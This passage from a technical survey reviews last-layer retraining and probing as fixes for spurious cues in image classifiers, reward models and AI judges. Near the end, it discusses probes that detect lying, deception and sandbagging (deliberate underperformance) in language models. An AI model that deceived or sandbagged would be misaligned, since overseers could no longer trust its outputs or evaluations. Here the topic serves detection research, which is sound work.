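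CelebA is better evidence than Waterbirds that networks can learn a core feature despite a misleading cue. On CelebA, a network trained from random weights went from 39.8% to 85.0% with a new head, while ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which may be too few to learn what a bird looks like from scratch, while CelebA has more than 160,000.

### Dominoes: decoding from networks that score zero

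The Dominoes experiments avoid the problem of pretraining by starting from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues made three versions of Shah and colleagues' stacked images. The top half is always a 0 or a 1 and serves as the cue. The bottom half determines the label and, depending on the version, shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top half agrees with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

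When the digit on top agreed with the label in every training image, all three networks scored 0% on their worst group because they followed that digit whenever the halves disagreed. The researchers then froze each network and fitted a logistic regression to its last-layer features, using balanced images. This decoded the bottom half with high accuracy for the 7s and 9s and for the clothes, but failed for the cars and trucks. When the digit agreed with the label in only 95% or 99% of training images, decoding worked on all three datasets and was nearly as accurate as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

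An extra control in the paper's appendix weakens the result at 100%, where the cue is perfect. The researchers trained a network on the top digits only, so that it never saw a bottom half, and then fitted a new head to its features for the full stacked images. This head still classified 92.5% of the 7s and 9s, 92.1% of the clothes and 61.4% of the vehicles correctly. Features for telling a 0 from a 1 are apparently useful for other simple shapes too. The misled network clearly beat this baseline only on the 7s and 9s, at 99%, and roughly matched it on clothes and vehicles. So when the cue is perfect, only one of the three datasets shows that the network learned the core feature during training, whereas all three show it when the cue sometimes fails.

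A related test used colored digits, with each class tied to a color. When color matched the class 99.5% of the time, a new head raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%. When color always matched, the new head raised it from 0% to 77.3%. A network trained without the link between color and class reached 94.5%, so the new heads recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Later theory is consistent with the failure on cars and trucks. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) analyzed small networks on artificial data and found that, under some assumptions, they keep only the features they learned at the start of training. If those simple features classify the training set perfectly, the network in effect loses the rest. With a few counterexamples in the training set, the cue alone can't classify every example correctly, so learning the harder feature would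 still improve the fit.

When the digit always matches the label, nothing in the training data indicates that the classifier should use the truck instead. Only the balanced images used to fit the new head do. The same would be true of a reward model trained on pairs in which the better answer was always longer.

### Cues that nobody planted

ImageNet also contains misleading cues, such as the backgrounds against which certain objects usually appear. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted heads to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to sort objects into nine broad classes. A head fitted on ordinary photos scored 92% on objects against a black background but 86% on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. A head fitted on the pasted images instead was modestly less affected by backgrounds. It assigned 11.2% of pasted images to the background's class, down from 14.8%, and 92.4% of its predictions stayed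 the same when the background changed, up from 87.5%.

Texture bias proved harder to correct. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, ImageNet networks usually classify it by texture. ResNet-50 chose the shape in 21.4% of such cases. Refitting only its head on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of the dataset repainted to remove the original textures, raised this figure to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the same images raised it to 81.4%, so the new head achieved about a fifth of the gain from full training. The new head also reduced accuracy on ordinary photos from 76.0% to 65.1%.

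When trained on a mix of ordinary and stylized photos, the new head came much closer to matching full training. It chose the shape 30.6% of the time, compared with 34.7% for full training, and their accuracy on ordinary photos was nearly the same, at 74.5% and 74.6%. Part of full training's advantage therefore depends on leaving ordinary photos out of the training data entirely.

### What determines the quality of the representation

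If a new head can do so much, specialized training methods may owe their success to the head as well. The leading such method was group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group DRO instead looks for the network weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. The network can only improve this objective by doing better on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The method needs a group label for every training example, while Deep Feature Reweighting needs them only for the held-out set.

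Group DRO also needs strong regularization. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves almost nothing for the objective to reduce. With standard settings on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues measured 41.1% accuracy on the worst group for both group DRO and ordinary training. With a much stronger penalty on the weights, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

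In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether group DRO produces better features or just a better last layer. They trained networks with and without group DRO, then retrained the last layer of each using Deep Feature Reweighting. The group DRO figures below are for networks stopped early, and the CivilComments figures use coarser groups than those in the earlier table.

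| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Ordinary, new head | Group DRO | Group DRO, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

Group DRO was far ahead before the networks got new heads, by 47 points on CelebA, but afterward the two methods were within 2 points of each other on every dataset. A new head barely improved the best group DRO networks, whose own last layers were already close to optimal. During training, group DRO mostly closes the head gap described in the previous section and leaves the representation about as useful to a linear head as it would otherwise be.

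Retraining the last layer also helped after longer training. Without early stopping, group DRO on Waterbirds dropped to 68.5%, but a new head brought it back up to 88.2%. Late in training, the last layer had put more weight on the cue, but the features for the bird were still there.

The choice of network mattered much more than the training method. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on satellite photos and chest X-rays. On all but the X-rays, worst-group accuracy with a new head rose almost linearly with the network's ordinary average accuracy. The best results, 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, came from ConvNext, a newer image network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Weight penalties and the length of training had little effect on the features. Random cropping, blending and similar changes to the training images sometimes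 helped a little and sometimes did harm. Blending pairs of satellite photos cut worst-group accuracy with a new head from 42% to 30%.

Improvements were smaller on the two less artificial datasets. On the satellite photos, where the groups are world regions, a new head raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 41.6%. Part of that gain probably came from adapting to newer photos, since the held-out and test images were both taken later than the training images. On the X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the cue was the chest drain doctors insert to treat it. The data contained no healthy patients with drains, so the researchers couldn't build a balanced set. The new head raised the worst-group area under the ROC curve only from 68.8% to 71.6%.

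### From labeled birds to judged text

Of all these datasets, MultiNLI is the closest to what an AI judge does, because the network has to compare two texts and the cue is a matter of wording. Izmailov and colleagues fitted heads to four language models before and after training them on the task:

| Model | New head on the untrained model | Own head after training | New head after training |
|---|---|---|---|
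| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 81.2% | 84.8% |

"Untrained" here means pretrained on general text but not yet trained on MultiNLI. Guessing among the three possible answers gets 33%, so the two BERT models started with almost no information that a linear head could use. Training on the misleading data supplied most of that information, the opposite of what happened on Waterbirds. It also made the misleading cue, negation words, easier to decode. For BERT-Base, worst-group accuracy at detecting them rose from 69.9% to 83.6%.

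In the table, a new head added between 2 and 8 points, whereas moving from BERT-Base to DeBERTa-Large added 15 points with each model's original head. DeBERTa-Large with its original head beat BERT-Base with a new one by more than 7 points. If evaluators behave similarly, a developer who can use a stronger base model should expect more from that than from a new head, although the two can be combined.

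These results are hard to apply to evaluators because the researchers knew the cue in advance, and on Waterbirds they had planted it themselves. They could therefore sort every held-out image into its group and build a balanced set. The developer of a reward model may know about length and formatting but not about other biases, and balancing a dataset for one cue leaves the others in place.

The labels on Waterbirds are also clean, because whether a gull is a waterbird doesn't depend on the background or on anyone's taste. Human preferences are noisier, and if they are noisier than the cue, *Freeze then Train* predicts that ordinary training will learn the core feature less well.

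A bird and its background occupy different pixels, so an experimenter can delete one and keep the other, but nobody can cleanly remove an answer's length or confident tone without changing its content. *RM-Bench* comes close by rewriting the same answer in several styles, though even a careful rewrite can change what an answer conveys. Qiu and colleagues add that the usual benchmarks pair a hard core feature with an unusually simple cue. Length is a simple cue, but flattery or a show of expertise may be nearly as complex as quality itself. In Qiu and colleagues' artificial data, networks learned such complex cues at the same time as the core feature, and methods that look for a separate, earlier phase of cue learning failed.

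These classifiers differ from an AI evaluator most in the core feature. ImageNet pretraining had already taught the network to recognize birds, so a linear head could extract the answer. To judge a proof or a long piece of code, a model has to work out whether it is correct, and these experiments don't show that an evaluator does so before it produces its score. If it doesn't, a new head will have no correctness feature to use, much like the head fitted to cars and trucks under a perfect cue, which did no better than a head on features learned from the digits alone.

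## What last-layer retraining needs and where it falls short

Kirichenko and colleagues had to know the cue before they could balance their held-out images. A year later, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) suggested in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that this might be unnecessary. They split a training set at random, trained a network on 95% of it, and refitted the last layer on the other 5%, which had the same misleading pattern as the rest. They balanced the data only by class, so that blond and non-blond faces, for example, appeared equally often, and they used no information about gender. Compared with class-balanced training on all the data, worst-group accuracy was up to 17% higher on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but lower on MultiNLI. They called the improvement a "free lunch" and couldn't explain it.

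Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), two of whom worked on the earlier study, investigated the cause of the gain in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They concluded that most of it comes from the balance of the data used to fit the head. A developer may therefore need to know what is wrong with a reward model to repair it this way.

### Two explanations that failed

Their first guess was neural collapse, the tendency of long training to pull the features of every example in a class toward the class average. Most landbirds in Waterbirds appear on land, so collapse would make the background part of the features for that class. The features of held-out images, which the network never trained on, wouldn't collapse, so a head fitted to them might escape the bias. Gradient descent also moves toward the head with the widest margin between classes, which earlier theory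 had linked to good worst-group accuracy under certain conditions.

Hill and colleagues' experiments supported neither part. They tracked the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between class averages, a ratio that goes to zero under full collapse. On all four datasets, this ratio dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The refitted head was still some distance from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin was also a weak predictor of the head's accuracy on that group, with correlations of just under 0.3 on Waterbirds, about 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments.

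### Group balance in the held-out data

The researchers then directly varied the group ratio, which is the size of the minority groups divided by the size of the majority groups. They tried five values from 0.05 to 1.0, separately for the network's training data and for the head's. They kept the total amount of data fixed and the classes equal in size. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ordinary networks on the examples that were reserved for the head in the other networks.

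Retraining helped when the head's data were better balanced than the network's and hurt when they were worse balanced. A head fitted at a given ratio had about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that ratio. Averaged over the ratios, the correlation between the two methods' worst-group accuracies was 0.997 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA, where individual correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.93. A correlation shows only that the accuracies rise and fall together, so the side-by-side comparison is better evidence.

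Hill and colleagues also ran the four benchmarks with their natural imbalance and no class balancing, and retraining gave no clear improvement on any of them. The image results were similar with a Swin Transformer, a network with a quite different design.

An even split isn't always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), which found that the best mix for this dataset overrepresents the large groups.

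### How class balancing changes the groups

Why, then, did LaBonte and colleagues see gains without group labels? Their own figures for worst-group accuracy give most of the answer:

| Dataset | Ordinary training, classes balanced | New head, no balancing | New head, classes balanced | New head, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.9% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 67.2% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
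| CivilComments | 61.4% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 69.2% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes changes the relative sizes of the groups inside them. In CivilComments, only 11% of comments are toxic. Giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight leaves the four groups with 31%, 19%, 21% and 29% of the total, close to an even 25% each, and the head does almost as well as one fitted to balanced groups. In CelebA, the same step raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to about 3%, which helps some but leaves a gap of 13 points. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so balancing them leaves the groups unchanged and accuracy barely moves.

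For Waterbirds, the heads in this table were trained on the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. Even the "no balancing" head was therefore trained on data in which the background did not predict the kind of bird.

Part of the apparent gain from last-layer retraining also came from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues balanced classes by sampling the rare class more often, which can badly damage worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments when the whole network is trained, but not when only a linear head is refit. When Hill and colleagues gave ordinary training the best balancing method for each dataset, retraining mostly just matched it. In a few combinations, retraining beat every ordinary run by at least one standard deviation, with three runs each, for reasons that are still unknown.

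Class balancing would probably do nothing for a reward model. The model trains on pairs of responses whose order is arbitrary, so the classes are already balanced, as they are in MultiNLI. To balance the data for length, a developer has to sort the pairs by whether the longer response won or lost.

Last-layer retraining can help even when the groups are only roughly balanced. LaBonte and colleagues started from fully balanced sets and replaced some of the worst group's examples with others from the same class. With a quarter of the worst-group examples left, retraining still achieved 67% of the full gain on average. For CelebA, that meant 23 blond men in a set of 368 faces.

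### Using the network's mistakes as a guide

Automatic feature reweighting tries to find the rare groups without labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (a different Qiu from the one behind *Complexity Matters*), train a network on 80% of the data and refit its head on the remaining 20%. Each example i in that 20% gets a weight proportional to

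β_y · e^(−γp_i)

Here p_i is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, β_y is one divided by the number of examples in class y, and γ sets how strongly mistakes count. At γ = 0, only class balancing remains. At γ = 4.4, an image whose correct label got a probability of 0.10 counts 42 times as much as one whose correct label got 0.95.

A network that relies on backgrounds makes most of its mistakes on birds with the wrong background, so these weights emphasize the rare groups. On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, the four groups got 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 92.9% for Deep Feature Reweighting with true group labels.

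The method did less well on CelebA, at 82.0% against 88.3%. The network also did poorly on blond women, who outnumber blond men by about 14 to 1, and they received most of the extra weight. To test whether a better formula would help, Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose weights from the original predictions and class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. Retraining on the same images with true group labels reached 86%, so the method lacked information about who belonged to the rare group.

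The method also assumes that the network's mistakes are the cases where the cue fails. In preference data, many confident mistakes may instead be bad labels. LaBonte and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they picked examples for the head by how badly the network had misclassified them. On CivilComments, this gave 62.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 79.1% when they picked examples on which the final network disagreed with an earlier snapshot. On MultiNLI, the misclassified examples were so hard that a refitted head's accuracy on them could be as low as 0%.

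All these methods fit the same kind of head to the same kind of features. They differ in which examples they train the head on and how much weight each one gets, so the repair comes from the data. Someone has to know the cue or have a good way of guessing which examples it fails on. Even the automatic methods above usually need a few examples with group labels to choose settings such as γ, although on Waterbirds Qiu and colleagues got nearly the full gain with five such examples.

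*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) notes that most methods for correcting frozen image-and-text models still need a person or a language model to name the misleading attribute, and that researchers test them almost entirely on datasets with only one such attribute. It proposes a method without this requirement and reports better results than earlier methods, including on UrbanCars, which has several misleading attributes at once. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts, uses a program to build balanced groups, and then refits only the head.

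### Skin lesions and colored patches

Knowing the cue isn't always enough, either. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used Deep Feature Reweighting to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign photos show a colored patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group of malignant images with patches, the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then refitted the head on a balanced set of 240 validation images.

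| Test images | Old head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that the worst group's score rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group where the old head did worst. After the repair, the lowest score is 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch. The usual measure compares the lowest group score before and after the repair, which gives a gain of 13 points rather than 21.

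On images without a patch, much of the change looks like a shift in the decision threshold. The average of the accuracies on benign and malignant lesions rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The original network was trained on about seven and a half benign images for every malignant one, while the new head was trained on equal numbers. The new head classifies more lesions of both kinds as malignant. That may well be desirable for a cancer screen, but it isn't evidence that the head uses better features.

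With the old head, adding a patch to a malignant lesion barely changed accuracy (65.0% against 64.4%), so the patch doesn't seem to have caused the missed cancers. With the new head, accuracy on malignant lesions is 13 points higher when there is a patch, so the new head isn't ignoring patches. It may have learned to use traces of pasting, because every patch on a malignant image was pasted in, in both the head's training data and the test data.

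Le and colleagues also looked at which units (the individual entries of h) the new head used. Refitting had set 96% of the weights to zero. Some of the dropped units responded only to patches or image borders, and some of the retained units responded only to lesions. But the head also kept units that responded to both, which were active over the lesion when it appeared alone but switched to the patch when a patch was present.

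When a unit responds to both the lesion and the patch, no weight on it can keep the lesion signal and drop the patch signal. In principle, a head could cancel the patch signal by subtracting another unit that responds only to patches. This works if the two signals add, but if the first unit stops responding to the lesion when a patch appears, the head can't recover the lesion signal from it. Le and colleagues suggest that some reliance on patches remains either because logistic regression selects units poorly or because the representation itself is too damaged. Their evidence doesn't settle which is right, because it consists of heat maps for selected images, and they warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

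### Whitening the features first

If logistic regression is the problem, a better way of fitting the head should help. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Fitting a head usually involves a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Suppose the representations have a standard deviation of 5 along the background direction and 1 along the bird direction. To move the score by one point per standard deviation, the head needs a weight of 0.2 on the background but 1 on the bird. The squared weights are 0.04 and 1, so the penalty for using the background is 25 times smaller. Gradient descent has a similar bias even without an explicit penalty, if a linear head can separate the classes perfectly.

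Whitening removes this discount. It rotates the features onto uncorrelated axes and divides each axis by its standard deviation, so every direction varies equally. It needs neither labels nor knowledge of the cue. For artificial data in which the cue agreed with the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the core feature, their theorem implies that a head fitted after whitening puts about 46 times as much effective weight on the core feature as on the cue. That figure is a limit for very large samples with more noise features than examples.

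On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over raw features and by 23.6 points over standardization, which rescales each feature separately and leaves the correlations between features in place. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Combined with Deep Feature Reweighting or automatic feature reweighting, it helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference elsewhere.

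Whitening is an invertible linear map, so every linear head on whitened features is also a linear head on the original ones. Whitening therefore can't lower L_lin, the best loss that any linear head can reach. So the Waterbirds gain came entirely from the head gap: a better head already existed, but the earlier fitting procedure hadn't produced it. This qualifies Hill and colleagues' finding, because here the data stayed the same and only the fit changed.

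Whitening helps only when the cue is a high-variance direction. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words aren't a high-variance direction in MultiNLI, and may even be useful for the task. Length could plausibly be one in a reward model, but we can't assume the same of flattery. Whitening also inflates directions that contain mostly noise, especially when there are about as many features as examples. The researchers use an adjusted estimate of the variances to limit this.

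### Changing how the network pools its features

A second extension concerns the step just before the head. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a grid of activations for each feature, showing how strongly the feature responds at each place in the image. The network then averages each grid into a single number, and those averages make up h. If a feature responds to a bird in one place and to water in another, the average mixes the two responses.

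Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this mixing on Dominoes images. They replaced the object (the core feature) with one from another image and recorded how much the output changed, then did the same with the digit. The score is the object's share of the total change, so a network that ignores the digit scores 100%. Single locations in the grids mostly scored close to 0% or 100%, but the averaged features scored in between.

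Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small attention module takes the grid as input and computes a weight for each location, so the weights differ from image to image. They train this module together with a new head on balanced data and keep everything before the module frozen.

| What they retrained | Object's share of the effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original network) | 69.9% |
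| Head | 81.6% |
| Head plus an extra layer on the averaged features | 83.0% |
| Head plus the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Head plus attention pooling | 95.2% |

A network trained without any link between digit and label scored 95.6%, so attention pooling removed nearly all of the excess reliance on the digit. The extra layer in the third row lets the head compute nonlinear functions of h, but it helped little, which suggests that the averaging had already made the distinction hard to recover. Most of the remaining problem was in the representation gap, at least for small heads, and reading the features before the averaging avoided it.

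The accuracy gains were smaller. Across six image datasets, attention pooling beat plain head retraining by 1.2 to 4.0 points on the groups where the cue fails. Retraining the last convolutional layer involved more parameters but helped less, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain attention pooling's advantage. On colored digits, where shape and color occupy the same pixels, attention pooling gave no gain.

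In a reward model, the attention layers determine what information reaches the last token's vector before the head reads it. A head that reads every token's vector could pick out the sentence with the false claim, much as attention pooling picks out the bird. That might help with a cue in a particular place, such as an opening "Undoubtedly". Length isn't located in any one token, so the colored digits are probably a better comparison for it.

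### Tests on large language models

Most of the evidence comes from image networks and from BERT, a language model with a small fraction of the parameters of a current evaluator. The closest tests on larger models don't plant a cue in an evaluator and then refit its head. One of them, *Less is Enough* (2026), a paper about generating training data, compares training a new head on a frozen language model with LoRA for toxicity detection and reward modeling. LoRA improved the reward model more than the new head did across the chat, safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The paper's training data weren't designed to counter a bias toward a particular cue, so the comparison shows the limits of a frozen representation in general rather than how well a new head can correct a bias.

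Probes for lying and deception are a closer match, since they too can pick up misleading cues. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested whether existing probes respond to truth or to something that usually accompanies it, such as the model's compliance with a request. When the researchers separated truth from compliance, all but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance. Their own probe, trained on data in which truth and compliance vary independently, avoided the problem. This fits the results of Hill and colleagues, since the activations contained a usable signal for truth, but a probe needed training data that broke the link with compliance in order to use it.

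Finding the right signal without such data is harder. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using role-playing scenarios, then tested them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The researchers split the activations into directions of decreasing variance and looked for a subset that would carry over to the new scenarios. Ranking the directions statistically did not identify that subset, whether the rankings used the training or the test scenarios. A language model judging the directions recovered part of the subset without seeing any test data.

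## A test on 50 AI judges: activations against verdicts

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the most direct test so far of whether AI judges' errors lie in the readout. They froze 50 open-weight judges and compared how well each judge's own verdict and a small probe fitted to its activations predicted which response people had preferred. If the probe does much better on pairs it wasn't fitted to, the activations contain usable information missing from the verdict.

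The judges come from 21 model families. The smallest has 360 million parameters, and nearly all have 34 billion or fewer. Most are general chat models, and six are purpose-built judges.

### How the probes work

The procedure for one judge and one benchmark is as follows:

1. Show the judge each pair of responses twice, once in each order. Record the activations of every layer at the position where the verdict comes next.
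2. Average over the two orders, so that a preference for whichever response comes first cancels out.
3. Reduce the activations to a few dozen numbers.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the human label from these numbers, with a penalty on the squared weights.
5. Fit on four fifths of the pairs and test on the remaining fifth, then rotate until the tests have covered every pair.
6. Repeat everything with shuffled labels. The result should be close to 50%, and a higher figure would point to a flaw in the procedure.

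The researchers also averaged the verdicts over both orders. If a judge gives a response a 0.80 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, the average is 0.55, so the response narrowly wins.

The probe has two versions, which differ in step 3. The lens probe uses the logit lens, which treats each layer as if it were the last by applying the model's final normalization and vocabulary matrix to that layer's vector. The probe then records how far the result favors one response. A judge with 40 layers yields 40 numbers, so the probe has 40 weights and a constant. The residual-stream probe skips the logit lens and compresses the raw activations to 48 numbers, along the directions in which the activations vary most.

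The lens probe reads every layer, and the residual-stream probe has access to everything the lens probe uses. Neither is quite a new head in the sense of the earlier sections, where h was the last layer's vector. A good score therefore shows that usable information exists somewhere in the network, but a linear head on the last layer might not be able to extract it.

### Results on LLMBar

The gap was widest on LLMBar's adversarial set, the 319 pairs in which the worse response tends to look better:

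| Method | Accuracy, mean of 50 judges |
|---|---|
| Verdict, one order | 48.3% |
| Verdict, both orders averaged | 45.6% |
| Lens probe | 75.8% |
| Residual-stream probe | 84.6% |
| Residual-stream probe, surface features removed | 68.6% |
| The same probe with shuffled labels | 50.7% |

Averaging over both orders lowered the verdicts' accuracy because position bias had partly hidden the judges' length bias. After averaging, 72% of the judges were less accurate than chance.

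Scores below chance result partly from how Zeng and colleagues built the set. They had four ChatGPT-based evaluators judge each candidate pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. The set consists of pairs that an earlier judge got wrong, so judges with similar biases will get many of them wrong too. On the easy pairs, the 50 judges had a median accuracy of 89%. The correct answers are fairly clear, since expert annotators agreed with each other on 95% of a sample of the adversarial pairs.

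A rule that always picks the shorter response gets 79.9% of the adversarial pairs right, which is better than the lens probe and less than 5 points below the residual-stream probe. The judges' activations encode length, so a probe trained on these labels could score well by learning to prefer shorter responses, without using any information about quality.

To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features of the responses, including length, position, formatting and some markers of wording. They used linear regression to remove their influence before fitting the probe. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, still 18 points above the shuffled-label control. The probe beat its control for all 50 judges.

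The headline gain is 39 points, from 45.6% to 84.6%, and the surface features account for 16 of them. The remaining 23 points still overstate the gain, because this control removes the effect of length from the probe but not from the verdict, where it lowers accuracy. In a fairer comparison, on a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4% and the order-averaged verdict 48.2%. That gap is 20 points, so about half of the headline gain comes from length.

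Even the 20 points may not all reflect quality. In 134 of the 319 pairs, a weak model wrote the correct response, while the wrong one usually came from a stronger model answering a similar but different instruction. A probe could therefore learn to pick the less polished writing. The nine features would account for some of this difference in polish, but probably not for fluency or tone. The control may also remove too much. If shorter responses in this set also follow the instruction more closely, removing length removes some information about quality, as in the earlier example of overlapping directions.

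Applying a fitted probe to a different benchmark gives some evidence about what it learned. A probe moved from LLMBar to RewardBench 2 without new labels lost 29 points. Across eight benchmarks, probes fitted on the others beat the judge's verdict on only one. A probe that had learned to recognize quality in general should have done better. Pooling training data from several benchmarks added only 3 points on a benchmark left out of the pool.

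Transfer between judges worked somewhat better. A probe fitted on 49 judges and applied to the remaining one, without any of that judge's labels, beat the judge's own verdicts by 7.7 points on LLMBar but did slightly worse on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

### Eight benchmarks and the surface-confound score

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on seven more sets of pairs. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena contain human votes on chat responses, PKU-SafeRLHF covers safety, and HH-RLHF covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

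To predict where a probe would help, the researchers defined a surface-confound score, which is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the lengths of the two responses. They computed it on held-out pairs from each benchmark. A score of 0.5 means length doesn't help predict the human label, and a score of 1 means length predicts it perfectly.

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
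|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
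| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

The lens probe beat the one-order verdict on every benchmark, by 11.7 points on average. The gain was positive in all 21 model families, and a second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same averages. But averaging the verdict over both orders, which needs no labels, alone adds 4.8 points. Compared with that baseline, the lens probe gained 30 points on LLMBar, 16 on RewardBench 2, and an average of 1.5 on the other six benchmarks. The residual-stream probe gained an average of 2.6 on those six.

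The surface-confound score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the lens probe's gain over the one-order verdict. The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out, and differences in the judges' average accuracy don't explain it. As a rule of thumb, Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest fitting a probe when the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise averaging over both orders.

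This correlation is weak evidence about quality, though, because a probe that learned only length would produce it too. Subtracting the one-order verdict's accuracy from the surface-confound score gives the gain of a classifier that uses only length. Across the eight benchmarks, that gain has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the score. The score may still be a useful guide to where a probe will raise accuracy, but it can't show whether the probe uses quality or length. The LLMBar controls are better evidence on that.

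The score for RewardBench 2 is also puzzling. Mukherjee and Sitaram write that the benchmark was built so that length predicts the label, but Malik and colleagues describe no such design. If a length rule won 96% of pairs across the whole benchmark, it would pick the one right response out of four at least 88% of the time, but the best model in Malik and colleagues' ranking averaged 84.1% across the six domains. The length cue may therefore come partly from how the judge study selected or formed its pairs. With all the measured surface features removed, the probe scored 8.6 points above its shuffled-label control on this benchmark, about half its margin on LLMBar.

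### Where the probes found nothing

JudgeBench is the most informative of the failures. Its correct and incorrect responses average 562 and 561 tokens, according to Tan and colleagues, so length can't account for many of the judges' errors. The order-averaged verdicts scored 54.5%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but neither probe beat them by more than 0.3 points.

Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute this to the missing surface cue, arguing that the probe had nothing to repair because the output had no length bias. But the judges were still wrong on nearly half of the pairs. A more natural reading is that their activations didn't encode which response was correct, at least not in a form that a small linear probe could use. The experiments on birds and backgrounds did not settle this case.

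JudgeBench activations contain other useful information. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) fitted linear probes to four judges to predict whether a verdict would change when the two responses swapped places. Given one pair whose verdict flipped and one whose verdict didn't, the probes ranked the flipping pair as riskier 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. They beat a baseline that combined the judge's stated confidence, its verdict logits, its choice and the response lengths. So a linear probe can detect unstable verdicts on pairs like these, which is easier than finding the right answer.

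On HH-RLHF, both probes scored 2 to 3 points below the order-averaged verdict. Fitting a probe to a limited number of noisy labels can lower accuracy overall.

The researchers also tried two benchmarks in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, where judges grade one answer at a time against a rubric. They predicted no gain from reading activations, because there is no second answer to compare for length or position. The judges' grades correlated with human grades at −0.006 and 0.013, and the probes' predictions at 0.017 and −0.053.

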